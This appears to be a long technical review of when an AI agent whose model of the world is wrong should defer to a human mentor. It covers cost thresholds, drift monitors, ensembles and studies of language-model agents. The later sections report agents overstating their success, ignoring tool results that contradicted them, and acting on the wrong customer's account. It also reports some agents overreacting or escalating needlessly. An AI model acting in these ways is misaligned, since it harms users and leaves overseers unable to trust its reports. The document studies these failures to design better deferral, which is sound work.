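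For the ticket, let the state be the result of the next toss. The shift then multiplies the odds of heads by e^λ, and the 0.55 ticket becomes worth buying when λ reaches about 0.20. The shifted distribution is then 0.0050 natural-log units from the fair coin, compared with 0.00005 for the 0.505 ticket. The true coin is 0.0002 from the fair coin. With any C between 0.0002 and 0.0050, an agent that defers when its best action could change would therefore defer over the 0.505 ticket but not the 0.55 one.

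Watson and Holmes say that how to choose C remains an open problem. The preferred decision can also depend on how the model is changed. In their fictitious health example, a model with 28 parameters slightly favoured treating patients as they fell ill over funding a vaccine. This preference reversed at a very small C because treatment had worse extreme outcomes. When they instead reweighted the simulated outcomes at random, treatment was still more likely to be the best choice, even under heavy reweighting.

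Even when a change to the model changes the best action, keeping the original action may lose little. In one study of breast cancer screening, the model's best schedule began at age 59 and repeated every 15 months. A small change to the model made the second-ranked schedule, which began at 55, the best. An agent that deferred for this reason might be asking its mentor to choose between two options of nearly equal value, so it should also check how much it could lose by choosing wrongly.

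Robert and Rousseau (2016), in *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, warn that the method can give a "fake impression of robustness" when the agent has a lot of data. If the coin agent applies the method to its posterior over the coin's bias instead of to the next toss, with C set at 2, the worst distribution moves the mean bias by about 0.03 after 1,000 tosses but by 0.004 after 62,500. The range shrinks just as fast on a long alternating stream, where the model is badly wrong. An agent that uses this method should therefore apply it to predicted outcomes.

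### When the agent misjudges what matters

All of these tests measure relevance by the agent's own loss function, which may be wrong. Robert and Rousseau recall a remark by the statistician Herman Rubin that a Bayesian decision depends only on the product of prior, likelihood and loss. An error in the loss therefore cannot be told apart from an error in the prior. They conclude that one should examine the loss function as critically as the model. If the agent had misread the 0.55 ticket and it really paid 1.10, the ticket would be worth buying at any bias above 0.5, and the error the agent dismissed as harmless would determine whether it should buy.

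A small average error can also hide a large error in a few cases. Suppose the coin is fair for 98% of tosses, but one person makes the other 2% and always gets heads. The overall share of heads is 51%, which the tolerance test accepts. If the agent sells tickets that pay 1 on heads for 0.55 each, it expects to gain 0.05 per ticket. A customer who knows about the trick will buy only when that person tosses, and the agent will lose 0.45 every time.

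An agent that measures how poorly its model fits the data may learn little about the quantity it needs. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study Bayesian decision-makers who know the distribution of the data exactly but have the wrong model. They show that, for a natural class of priors, belief concentrates on the best-fitting parameter only if the prior treats misspecification as negligible, and that this result fails under small changes to the prior. They also note that data can put a lower limit on how wrong a model is, but never an upper limit.

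If an agent assumes an upper limit on its model's error, its estimate can become more precise as the evidence against the model grows. Suppose two thermometers measure the same liquid, and the agent assumes that the square root of the sum of their squared errors is at most 2 degrees. If they agree, the true temperature could be up to 1.4 degrees either side of the reading. If they differ by 2.8 degrees, only temperatures within 0.2 degrees of the midpoint satisfy the assumption. Andrews and colleagues instead propose intervals whose width is proportional to the measured misfit. These would widen as the thermometers diverged, but would shrink to a point if both were wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

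There are several replies to these objections, and each requires something from outside the agent's own calculation:

- **The mentor can choose the losses.** Decision calibration works for a whole set of loss functions, so a mentor can include decisions that the agent does not expect to face. A larger set requires more data, and including every possible decision amounts to full calibration.
- **The agent can test subgroups.** If it records who tossed the coin, ten heads in a row from the same person are already a one-in-1,024 event under the fair-coin model. If nothing in its records distinguishes that person's tosses, the data look exactly like those from a 0.51 coin.
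- **The agent can report small errors without handing over control.** Box advises statisticians to give their scientific colleagues several plausible explanations of odd data and to help design the next experiment to distinguish them. A mentor could review such reports periodically.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *All Models Are False*, a section of her book on statistical inference, that people can use false models to find out true things. In *Excursion 4 Tour IV* (2023), she calls a model adequate for a problem if it lets one assess how well a proposed solution has been probed. By this standard, the agent's record on the 0.55 ticket is good evidence about an average toss, because 62,500 tosses would almost certainly have revealed a bias of 0.56, but it is poor evidence about tickets that a well-informed customer chooses to buy.

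### Setting the threshold from costs

Once the agent and its mentor have agreed which errors matter, the agent should defer when the probability q that its model has such an error exceeds a threshold that depends on four quantities. Acting on a model with such an error causes a loss M. Handing over takes k of the mentor's time and, if the model was adequate, causes a further loss F, such as a delay. The mentor fails to prevent the loss M with probability e.

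Acting alone costs qM on average. Handing over costs k + (1 − q)F + qeM. The agent should therefore defer when

q > (k + F) ÷ [(1 − e)M + F]

If the agent starts with a probability π that its model has such an error, Bayes' rule turns this into a threshold for the likelihood ratio, the evidence for the error over the model:

[(1 − π) ÷ π] × (k + F) ÷ [(1 − e)M − k]

The table uses k = F = 1, e = 10% and π = 0.1%.

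| Cost of a missed failure, M | Probability of failure at which to defer | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 250 |
| 100 | 2.2% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.22% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.022% | 0.22 |

If the loss is 100, the threshold is close to 20, the value that corresponds to a 5% limit on false alarms. If the loss is 10,000, the agent should defer before it has any evidence, and act alone only once the data favour its model by about 4.5 to 1. If (1 − e)M is below k, the agent should never defer.

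The likelihood ratio must be for an error large enough to change the agent's decision. For an agent offered the 0.55 ticket, the alternative to a fair coin could be a coin with a bias of 0.56. If the true bias is 0.51, the evidence for 0.56 over the fair coin falls by a factor of more than 100 every thousand tosses. The agent therefore becomes less likely to defer, even as evidence grows that the coin is not exactly fair.

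Zhao and colleagues discuss a simpler case, in which the loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and β for "I don't know". The best rule is to answer only when the most probable answer has a probability of at least 1 − β. This is the same threshold with M = 1, k = β and the other losses set to zero. But q now comes from the model's own forecast, so the rule works only if the agent's confidence is calibrated.

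Waiting for stronger evidence also means acting on a wrong model for longer. In the earlier simulations of a 65% coin, cutting the limit on false alarms from 5% to 0.5% delayed the alarm by about 50 tosses. Suppose the model is right in 99% of deployments and acting on a wrong one loses c per toss. The stricter threshold then saves at most about 0.045 × (k + F) per deployment, while the delay loses 0.5c. It is worthwhile only if k + F, the loss from a needless hand-over, exceeds about 11c.

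π and M are the weakest inputs. They are as hard to estimate as the probability reserved for a catch-all hypothesis and the loss if that hypothesis is true. Frequent needless calls may also make the mentor careless, which would raise the mentor's error rate e and therefore the threshold for every later call.

### Wider predictions instead of a hand-over

When a mentor is expensive or slow, an agent can keep control but adjust its forecasts to reflect the failure of its models. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the ordinary posterior with the predictively oriented posterior, which Liu and colleagues used in their test. This posterior scores the blended forecast of all the hypotheses and gives each one a weight that roughly reflects the share of the data it describes best.

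Consider again an agent whose only hypotheses are that a coin's bias is 1/3 or 2/3. With enough data, its forecasts would be as follows:

| True bias | Ordinary posterior | Predictively oriented posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.50, with equal weights |
| 0.51 | 2/3 | 0.51, with a weight of 53% on 2/3 |
| 0.70 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the first two rows, a blend of the hypotheses matches the truth exactly, which McLatchie and colleagues call convex recovery. In the last row, no blend does better than the best single hypothesis. They call this trivial misspecification, although the remaining error is not necessarily small. The agent then puts all its weight on 2/3 and can't tell from its weights that the model is wrong.

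McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the new posterior predicts better than the ordinary one whenever a blend of hypotheses beats each one alone. If the model is right, the two posteriors perform almost equally well. McLatchie and colleagues guarantee calibrated forecasts only under convex recovery.

In one experiment with the predictively oriented posterior, a regression coefficient switched at random between +2 and −2, while the model assumed it was fixed. An ordinary Bayesian posterior with normal noise would settle near 0, a value the coefficient never takes, whereas the predictively oriented posterior can keep weight on both +2 and −2. If an action were safe only for outcomes near 0, an agent using the ordinary posterior would take it with increasing confidence. An agent using the predictively oriented posterior would see the danger in its wider forecast, and could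 then choose another action or use the cost threshold to decide whether to call its mentor.

Watson and Holmes derive a blunter way to widen forecasts by raising each forecast probability to a power below 1 and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With a power of one half, a forecast of 90% heads becomes 75%. This protects against errors of any kind, but it also makes a correct model's forecasts too wide. The predictively oriented posterior widens only when the data justify it.

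However, there is no simple rule for updating this posterior after each observation, so an agent that runs for a long time may have to recompute it from all its data. Wider forecasts also cannot replace a mentor who knows about a pattern the model lacks or an action the agent has not tried.

Even when blending works, it can hide the problem from the mentor, much as raising the assumed noise does in a Kalman filter. Box reports that some statisticians worry that automatically giving less weight to odd observations may distract from clues to a discovery. An agent that has learned to forecast the switching coefficient as an even mixture of +2 and −2 will make well-calibrated predictions, but its mentor might be able to find out what causes the switch. The agent should therefore report when its weights stay spread out as data accumulate, even if it doesn't need to hand over control.

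## Changed data and wrong hypotheses are different faults

When a failure is serious enough to report, the mentor needs to know what kind of fault caused it. A wrong model can fail even if its data never change, and a large change in inputs doesn't always make a correct model fail. People usually suspect that the data have changed, and most monitoring tools look for that.

Suppose an agent drives a car and predicts its braking distance from its speed v, in metres per second. The true distance in metres is v² ÷ 10, plus random variation that the agent knows has a standard deviation of 1 metre. One version of the agent considers every rule of the form kv², so its hypothesis class contains the true rule. Another considers only straight lines, a + bv. Town speeds run from 8 to 12 and motorway speeds from 28 to 32.

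| | Class contains the truth (kv²) | Class omits the truth (a + bv) |
|---|---|---|
| Data stay the same | Town driving only. The predictions are right. | Equal amounts of town and motorway driving from the first day. The agent predicts 2.1 m at a speed of 8, where the car needs 6.4 m. |
| Data change | The car moves from town to motorway. The agent predicts 90 m at a speed of 30, which is right. | The car makes the same move. The agent predicts 50 m at a speed of 30, where the car needs 90 m. |

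The coin agent watching alternating bits belongs in the top right cell, because its stream follows the same rule from beginning to end.

The move to the motorway is a covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the outcome for each input does not. Worn brakes would cause a concept shift, in which the same speed leads to a longer stopping distance. If wear raised k from 0.10 to 0.13, the first agent's hypothesis class would still contain the true relationship, and new data would correct its estimate.

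### A straight line that passes its tests

After 100 stops in town, the best straight line is about 2v − 9.9, which is never more than 27 centimetres from the true curve at town speeds. If the line were correct, the total squared error would be about 98, with a standard deviation of 14, and the misfit adds only 1.4. Even a test designed to find curvature, at the 5% level, would detect it only 22% of the time.

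On the motorway, the line predicts a distance of 50 metres at a speed of 30. Allowing for uncertainty about the line and for random variation, the agent is 95% sure that the distance is between 46 and 54 metres, but the car needs 90.

A test that compares new speeds with old ones detects the move to the motorway at once. If the inputs had not changed, the probability that the first three motorway speeds would all exceed the 100 earlier ones would be about one in 177,000. The alarm is correct, but the diagnosis "the inputs have changed" wrongly suggests that the old line was right before the move, when it had been wrong from the first stop.

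The agent with the right class also triggers the input alarm, since it sees the same speeds. Its town stops determine k to within about 1%, so it predicts 90 metres, give or take 2.6. Any remaining error shrinks after a few motorway stops.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If the class contains the truth, ordinary maximum likelihood on the old data is the best possible method for the new inputs, up to a constant factor. The change of inputs affects only precision. The method's error is proportional to a ratio comparing how informative the new and old inputs are about the parameters, divided by the number of observations. For the braking agent this ratio is about 76, so it needs about 76 town stops to learn as much about k as it would from one motorway stop.

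If the class omits the truth, maximum likelihood loses this guarantee. Ge and colleagues show that giving more weight to old observations that resemble the new inputs can then be the best method in some worst cases. But the weights must be bounded, which rules out going from town stops to motorway stops, because the ranges don't overlap. Where the ranges do overlap, weighting finds the line that best fits the new range, but it doesn't expand the class beyond lines.

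### What each kind of test compares

Some monitors compare new observations with old ones without using the model's predicted probabilities. A conformal test martingale does this by scoring each observation, ranking each new score among the earlier ones, and betting on the ranks. If the order of the observations carries no information, the ranks are spread evenly, so betting on them yields no profit on average, and Ville's inequality limits false alarms as it does for other e-processes.

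Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones. The choice of score determined what the martingale could detect. With a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, the median delay before detection was 70 red wines when the score was the signed prediction error and 222 when it was the size of the error. With a score that ignored quality and measured only the distance to the nearest training wine, the delay was 29. Vovk and colleagues note that error scores don't signal a change if the model still predicts well on the new inputs, which is reasonable because it then needs no retraining.

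The same design misses a model that has always been wrong, because its new errors look like its old ones. Farran's calibration monitor shares this limit, and it may also raise an alarm when calibration improves. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) sensibly verifies a model's calibration before watching for its loss. That first check would catch many faults present from the start, though not the town driver's line.

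Other tests compare outcomes with the model's own predictions, as predictive checks do, or compare its losses with a limit. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a limit, and raises an alarm only when the average loss rises too far above its level under normal conditions. If the loss was already high under normal conditions, that alone won't trigger an alarm. The table shows how each kind of test would respond to the braking agents.

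| What the test compares | Needs outcomes? | Line, mixed driving from the first day | Line, moved to motorway | kv², moved to motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs with old inputs | No | Quiet | Alarm | Alarm |
| New errors with old errors | Yes | Quiet | Alarm | Quiet |
| Outcomes with predictions | Yes | Alarm | Alarm | Quiet |
| Losses with a limit | Yes | Depends on the limit | Alarm | Quiet |

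Only comparing predictions with outcomes gives the right answer in all three cases, and it has to wait for the outcomes. A braking distance is known within seconds, an early mortgage repayment within a month, and the outcome of a 12-month inflation forecast after a year. Input tests need no such wait, but *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that the size of a shift does not determine its effect. Losing a whole group of data columns may hardly matter, while a short delay in updating one feature may do serious damage.

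*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) reviews methods that use disagreement between models in place of missing outcomes. This can work if the models differ where the data leave the answer uncertain. But nearly all straight lines with a good fit to the town stops predict between 47 and 54 metres at a speed of 30. These predictions agree closely, but they are all about 40 metres too low.

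*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two martingales. One tracks only the inputs, and the other tracks the errors after reweighting the old data to resemble the new inputs, so that a mild change in inputs does not set it off. If only the input martingale rises, the method treats the shift as harmless. If both rise, it diagnoses an input shift too extreme to adapt to. If only the error martingale rises, it diagnoses a concept shift. The paper's example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An influx of young patients should not raise an alarm, but a new microbe that is especially severe in children should.

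In tests on three data sets with concept shifts, the error martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked losses directly under the same limit on false alarms. But none of the rule's three diagnoses is that the hypothesis class is wrong. If both martingales rose when the straight-line agent reached the motorway, the rule would diagnose a change in the inputs.

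*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) uses a small set of new outcomes to test two assumptions together, that the outcomes for each input are unchanged and that the weights are right. A rejection shows that at least one assumption is false, but a pass confirms neither, because some changes leave the scores the same. For example, if the score is the size of the error, it stays the same when a model's predictions go from 1 metre too long to 1 metre too short.

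### Monitors for loans and shifted outcomes

Xu's mortgage monitor bets on which loans are repaid early and not on how many. It models the log-odds that loan i is repaid early in month t as

α_t + β θ_i

where θ_i is the log-odds that the lender's model gave. A fall in interest rates raises α_t for every borrower. Suppose two loans have odds of 1 to 50 and 1 to 100, and exactly one of them is repaid. The chance that it is the first is 2/3. If lower rates triple both odds, the chance is still 2/3. Xu can therefore test β, the strength of the link between scores and repayments, without knowing α_t.

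Xu's test was slower to detect a change than a chart that kept a running total of evidence from the scores. In simulations where β fell from 1 to 0.55 over a year, the test took a median of 45 months to detect the change, and the chart took 16. However, the chart also raised an alarm in 81% of runs where only the level had changed, while Xu's test raised none. Before the simulations, Xu had set a target of at most half the delay of the best rival, and the test missed it.

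The monitor also does not flag an error that was there from the start. A model whose stated odds are right has a β of 1, but Xu's main model began with 0.759, so it exaggerated the differences between borrowers. The alarm sounds only if β falls clearly below 0.646. Annual retraining may not remove such an error, and it can also set off alarms. Xu's test for any change in β signalled in January 2005, the month of the model's first retraining after monitoring began.

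Xu separately tested whether the formula had the right shape by adding a squared term. If the shape were right, a 5% test should reject it in about 7 of 144 months. The test rejected it in 16 months for the retrained model and in 47 for a model left unchanged since 2003. A wrong shape can make a steady relationship look as if it had changed. In a simulation with much more curvature than the real data, the best-fitting β fell from 1.18 to 0.92 when the average score drifted by half a standard deviation, even though the relationship between scores and repayments stayed the same.

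Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, studies label shift, in which some outcomes become more common but the inputs that go with each outcome stay the same. A hospital might, for instance, see more cases of a disease whose symptoms have not changed. The user proposes a weight w(y) for each outcome y before monitoring starts, and the corrected forecast is

w(y) × p(y | x) ÷ Z(x)

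where p is the original forecast for input x and Z(x) makes the total equal to one. A bettor who backs the corrected forecast multiplies their wealth by w(y) ÷ Z(x) at each observation.

In Choi's simulations, with a 5% limit on false alarms, the test wrongly confirmed a shift in 3.25% of runs. It confirmed a real shift of one standard deviation within 50 observations in 96.3% of runs. Choi also tested an overconfident model on unshifted outcomes. The test wrongly confirmed a shift in 36% of runs when the true variance was twice what the model assumed, and in 91% when it was four times as large. The model had been wrong from the start, so the user would have corrected it for a change that never happened. Choi advises checking calibration before deployment. Proposing the wrong weights is less harmful, since it makes real shifts harder to confirm but does not raise the false-alarm rate.

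### The limits of detecting unfamiliar inputs

A simpler safeguard is to defer whenever out-of-distribution detection flags a single input as unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common methods measure something other than this unlikeness. Some measure how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to choose, but a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat. In the paper's tests on 14 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, uncertainty-based methods missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

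Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, and the distance measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Scores improve slowly as models get larger.

Bayesian methods have the same problem that misled the coin agent. The posterior narrows as familiar data accumulate, and Li and colleagues found that detection of unfamiliar inputs then got worse. An extra class for "anything else" worked only when its training examples resembled the unfamiliar inputs that came later. The catch-all hypothesis has the same difficulty.

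Some of these limits are provable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no algorithm can learn to separate them in every case. Under some conditions, this is impossible even without overlap. The paper also gives conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style, and concludes that no single algorithm will work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) reaches a similar "no free lunch" result.

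Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise the same alarm for both braking agents on the motorway. It would raise no alarm for the straight-line agent that had driven at both speeds from the first day, because none of that agent's inputs would be unfamiliar.

### Retrain or ask for a new hypothesis

An input alarm is still a good reason to defer if the first mistake could be disastrous. The straight-line agent would start braking 50 metres from an obstacle when it needed 90, so it cannot wait to see the outcome before deferring. The agent with the right class would not need to hand over, but neither agent can tell from its speeds which one it is.

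Once outcomes are available, the agent can find out what went wrong by checking familiar inputs again. If the car still stops in 10 metres at a speed of 10, the process has not changed there, and the line failed because its hypothesis class was too narrow. If the car now needs 13 metres, the brakes have probably worn. Retraining then works for the agent that uses kv², and its new estimate of k holds at every speed.

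Retraining the straight-line agent only moves the error to other speeds. A line fitted to motorway stops alone is about 6v − 89.9. It passes the same checks there as the old line did in town, but at a speed of 10 it predicts a braking distance of −30 metres. Fitting one line to both sets of stops exposes the fault, because the line's typical error is about 2.5 metres and the agent expects 1. Discarding old data is sensible when the brakes have worn, but here it would remove the evidence that the hypothesis class is wrong.

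The mentor's task therefore depends on the fault. If the data have changed, the mentor may only need to approve retraining or supply recent outcomes, but if the hypothesis class is wrong, the agent needs a hypothesis it does not have. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that practitioners detect shifts easily but struggle to tell technical failures from harmless changes, and that teams ask subject experts to explain the shifts. The agent can help by sending its history of fitted parameters with the alarm. If the slope is 2 in town, 6 on the motorway and 2 again back in town, it varies with the inputs, and a mentor who saw that record would have good reason to replace the straight line instead of refitting it.

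## What neural networks and language-model agents do when their model is wrong

A mentor can read the braking agent's hypotheses, a + bv, and see what they leave out. A neural network has no written list of hypotheses, and neither does an agent built on a language model, which is a network trained to continue text. Only experiments can show whether such systems detect that their model of the world is wrong, and whether they then ask for help.

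### What takes the place of a hypothesis class

Jiménez and colleagues define a network's hypothesis space as the set of predictive distributions its weights can produce. This space is enormous for a large network, but training reaches only a small part of it, so in practice the hypothesis class is the set of functions training is likely to find.

A language-model agent also has a working picture of its task, made up of the user's request, the results of its tools and its own notes. If it wrongly assumes that a folder is empty, it can correct the assumption by writing one sentence. The coin agent could not do this, because its model class did not include alternation. Most experiments on language-model agents therefore test a milder problem than strict misspecification, in which the agent acts on a false assumption but could easily state the true one.

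### Ensembles that share an error

A deep ensemble trains several copies of a network from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. It uses the disagreement among the copies to estimate epistemic uncertainty. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar inputs, although the advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

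Disagreement cannot reveal an error that all the copies share. If f is the true value, μ_m the prediction of copy m and μ̄ the average prediction, then

average of (μ_m − f)² = (μ̄ − f)² + average of (μ_m − μ̄)²

The ensemble can compute only the last term. That term is small for the straight-line models, whose predictions of motorway braking distance were close to each other but about 40 metres too short.

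Jiménez and colleagues found that ensembles can also underestimate the last term. In a simulation where they knew the true process, they generated 20 data sets and trained 10 networks on each, starting from different random weights. The predictions varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of 10, whose members all learn from the same data.

*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) studied networks that make predictions on a graph, such as a road map, by mixing information from neighbouring points. On one set of traffic speeds, an ensemble of five networks predicted speeds more accurately than a trivial forecast that gave every location the same normal curve. But the ensemble was so overconfident that it typically gave the true speeds just over a third of the probability density that the trivial forecast did. Ensemble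 members barely disagreed on any of the eight data sets. When the inputs shifted and errors grew, the ensemble's improvement over a single network stayed below 3%.

They partly explain this with a bound. If the members fit the training points exactly, the total variance of their predictions is at most

(ρ − E_min) ÷ λ

Here ρ limits how much the predictions vary between neighbouring points, E_min is the least variation that any exact fit requires, and λ is small when some points are poorly connected to the training points. The formula does not include the true values elsewhere on the graph. If the speed changes abruptly between two roads with no training data, networks that favour smooth predictions will still agree with each other.

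The result depends on the kind of network. In computer vision, ensembles typically give test data about 20% more probability than a single network does, while on these graphs the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for regression. A Bayesian version of the traffic network also beat the trivial forecast. But theory offers no general assurance. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) again assumes realizability when it analyses ensembles, meaning that some setting of the weights generates the data.

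### Stated confidence

A language model can state how likely it is to succeed at a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models for this estimate before each of 1,140 Python programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

Estimates made after the work are not much better. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents judged finished attempts at 100 difficult software tasks without seeing the test results. The GPT agent predicted success 73% of the time, but the true rate was 35%. The Gemini agent predicted success 77% of the time against a true rate of 22%, and the Claude agent 61% against 27%. The agents were 5.5 times as likely to predict success confidently on a failed task as to doubt a successful one.

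If a model's overconfidence were the same on every task, a designer could measure it and subtract it. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared predicted with actual success on two sets of command-line tasks, one harder than the other. The gap between the two rates was 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one for the best-calibrated model, and 38 and 41 for the worst. Subtracting the gap measured on the easier set would have removed most of the gap on the harder one.

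These studies vary the difficulty of familiar kinds of work, mostly programming. They do not show how a model's confidence behaves on a kind of task that is new to it, which is the case that matters most for misspecification.

### Learned rules for asking

Designers can also train a system to hand over, using records of when it was right. In learning to defer, a model f and a selector s are trained together on past cases for which an expert's answers are available. The loss on a case is

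- 1 if the model keeps the case and is wrong
- 1 + δ if the selector passes it to the expert and the expert is wrong
- δ if the selector passes it on and the expert is right

where δ is the cost of asking. Because the selector learns from real outcomes, it can find cases in which the model is confidently wrong. A selector trained on mixed driving could learn to pass the straight-line braking agent's slowest stops to a mentor, even though the agent itself has no doubts about them. But a selector trained only in town would have no examples from which to learn that the line fails on the motorway.

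Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, show that choosing between the model's prediction and the expert's can waste information that the other has. In their example, a diagnosis has four possible values, determined by two yes-or-no facts. The model has access to one fact and the expert to the other, so each is right half the time, and no rule for choosing between them does better. A system that asks the expert for the missing fact and combines the two is always right.

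Their alternative, learning to ask, trains a second model that also receives the expert's information. With a limit on the share of cases in which it may ask, the best policy is to ask when

expected loss without the expert − expected loss with the expert > τ

where the limit determines τ. If the system may ask in 10% of cases, it asks in the tenth where it expects the information to help most. Both expected losses have to be estimated from past cases, so the rule has the same weakness as the selector on inputs unlike any before.

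Training can also make stated confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its eventual success in a text-based environment. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, without getting worse at them. It did not learn to tell which of several attempts at the same task would fail. Such an agent could hand over tasks it usually fails, but its confidence would not show when a false assumption had spoiled a particular attempt.

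### Programs that run and are still wrong

Predictive checks can directly test a hypothesis that a language model writes as a program. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied probabilistic programs, which describe how data arise and let standard software compute the posterior. Such a program can run without errors and still describe the data badly, for example by assuming a normal curve for data full of extreme values.

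Their benchmark has 20 specifications, each with a correct program, a faulty one that also runs, and a way to generate data. With ten data sets for each specification, there are 200 cases, covering 14 kinds of misspecification. A program fails the checks in any of these cases:

- An observed statistic, such as the maximum or the number of zeros, has a posterior predictive tail probability below 0.01.
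- The sampling software shows signs of not having explored the posterior properly.
- The average log probability of held-out data is more than 0.15 below that of a reference program.

| Test | Faulty programs detected | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests (the program runs and returns output of the right form) | 0% | 0% |
| Checks without any reference program | 62% | 2% |
| Same, with the best of a small library of standard models as reference | 78% | 2% |
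| Checks with the correct program as reference | 88% | 2% |

The 88% is an upper bound because the test uses the correct program, and anyone who had that program would not need the test. The checks were weakest where the chosen statistics did not reflect the fault. They caught only 26% of errors in the function linking inputs to outcomes, because the faulty programs often reproduced the statistics being checked. Simulation-based calibration, which tests a program on data simulated from its own assumptions, detected just 5% of faults when used alone.

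Xu and colleagues then asked 15 language models to repair faults that a reader could not spot from the code. Over 228 matched attempts, the models fixed 46% of programs when told which feature of the data the program failed to reproduce, 36% when told only that the program might be wrong, and 27% when told that all unit tests had passed. A test that cannot fail was therefore worse than no test, because it gave the models a reason to leave a wrong program alone. GPT-5.1 gained most from the predictive checks, fixing 92% of programs with them and 33% without. The weakest models fixed almost nothing in any condition.

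Faults also appeared without anyone planting them. Nine models wrote programs from neutral descriptions, and 15% to 47% of their working programs were misspecified, depending on the model. For 98 of these programs, all written by the seven more capable models, feedback from the checks led to a successful repair 84% of the time, compared with 71% for a review by another language model.

This is encouraging for self-testing, because a capable model can supply the new hypothesis that a fixed Bayesian class lacks. But the experimenters' software ran the checks and reported the result, without the models deciding to run them. The checks also cannot distinguish between programs that predict the same data but assume different causes, so a program could pass and still give bad advice about an intervention.

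### Evidence that agents see and do not use

In runs that fail, agents have often received evidence of their error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The study covers only failed runs, so it does not show how often agents catch their mistakes. An annotator that knows a run failed may also rate the warning as more obvious than it was at the time.

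*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by pairing tasks. Each of its 263 tasks has two versions that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28%.

For problems that appear only while the agent is working, Liu and colleagues identified the first tool result that showed the problem. Of the agents that failed to hold back, 74% had received that result and went ahead anyway, 23% never saw it, and 3% acted before they could have seen it.

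They also used signal detection theory, which separates how well an agent distinguishes two kinds of case from how readily it holds back. If H is the share of cases in which it rightly abstains, F is the share in which it wrongly abstains, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means the agent is better at telling when it should abstain, and a higher c means a stronger tendency to act. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had almost the same d′, 1.73 and 1.78, but c was 0.01 for Opus and 0.47 for GPT-5.5. These values imply that Opus abstained in about 80% of the cases where it should have and 19% of those where it shouldn't have, compared with about 66% and 9% for GPT-5.5. A designer could change c with different instructions or incentives, but if d′ is low, making the agent ask more often would mostly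 add needless questions.

How the evidence appears also matters. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to carry out requests such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations matched that name. They varied only what the search returned.

| Search result when two reservations match | Earlier agents that acted without asking | Newest models |
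|---|---|---|
| The first reservation only | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

The earlier group had 36 agents, and the newest models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The earlier agents acted 80% of the time when only one reservation existed, so the note made no difference to them. Most of the earlier agents reported the count correctly when asked separately, but most of those that did still acted in at least a quarter of the runs. When a count revealed the second reservation, the newest models always opened it and then did not act.

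An agent cannot learn from the first row of the table that a second reservation exists, so the argument about observationally equivalent environments applies, even to better models. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, the newest models changed the wrong customer's account in about one in five conversations when the search returned that customer first. Requiring the customer's street in the search removed the errors for customers who gave their street truthfully, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

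Noticing a problem early does not guarantee a good response. In *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026), agents given conflicting information most often first mentioned the conflict in the first tenth of their work, but often did nothing about it. Special instructions made most of them escalate more but answer less accurately. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), where agents manage a simulated inventory, the two models that detected disruptions fastest had higher costs than a simple reordering rule. They overreacted, buying so much expensive protection that it cost more than the shortages it prevented would have.

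### When agents are blocked

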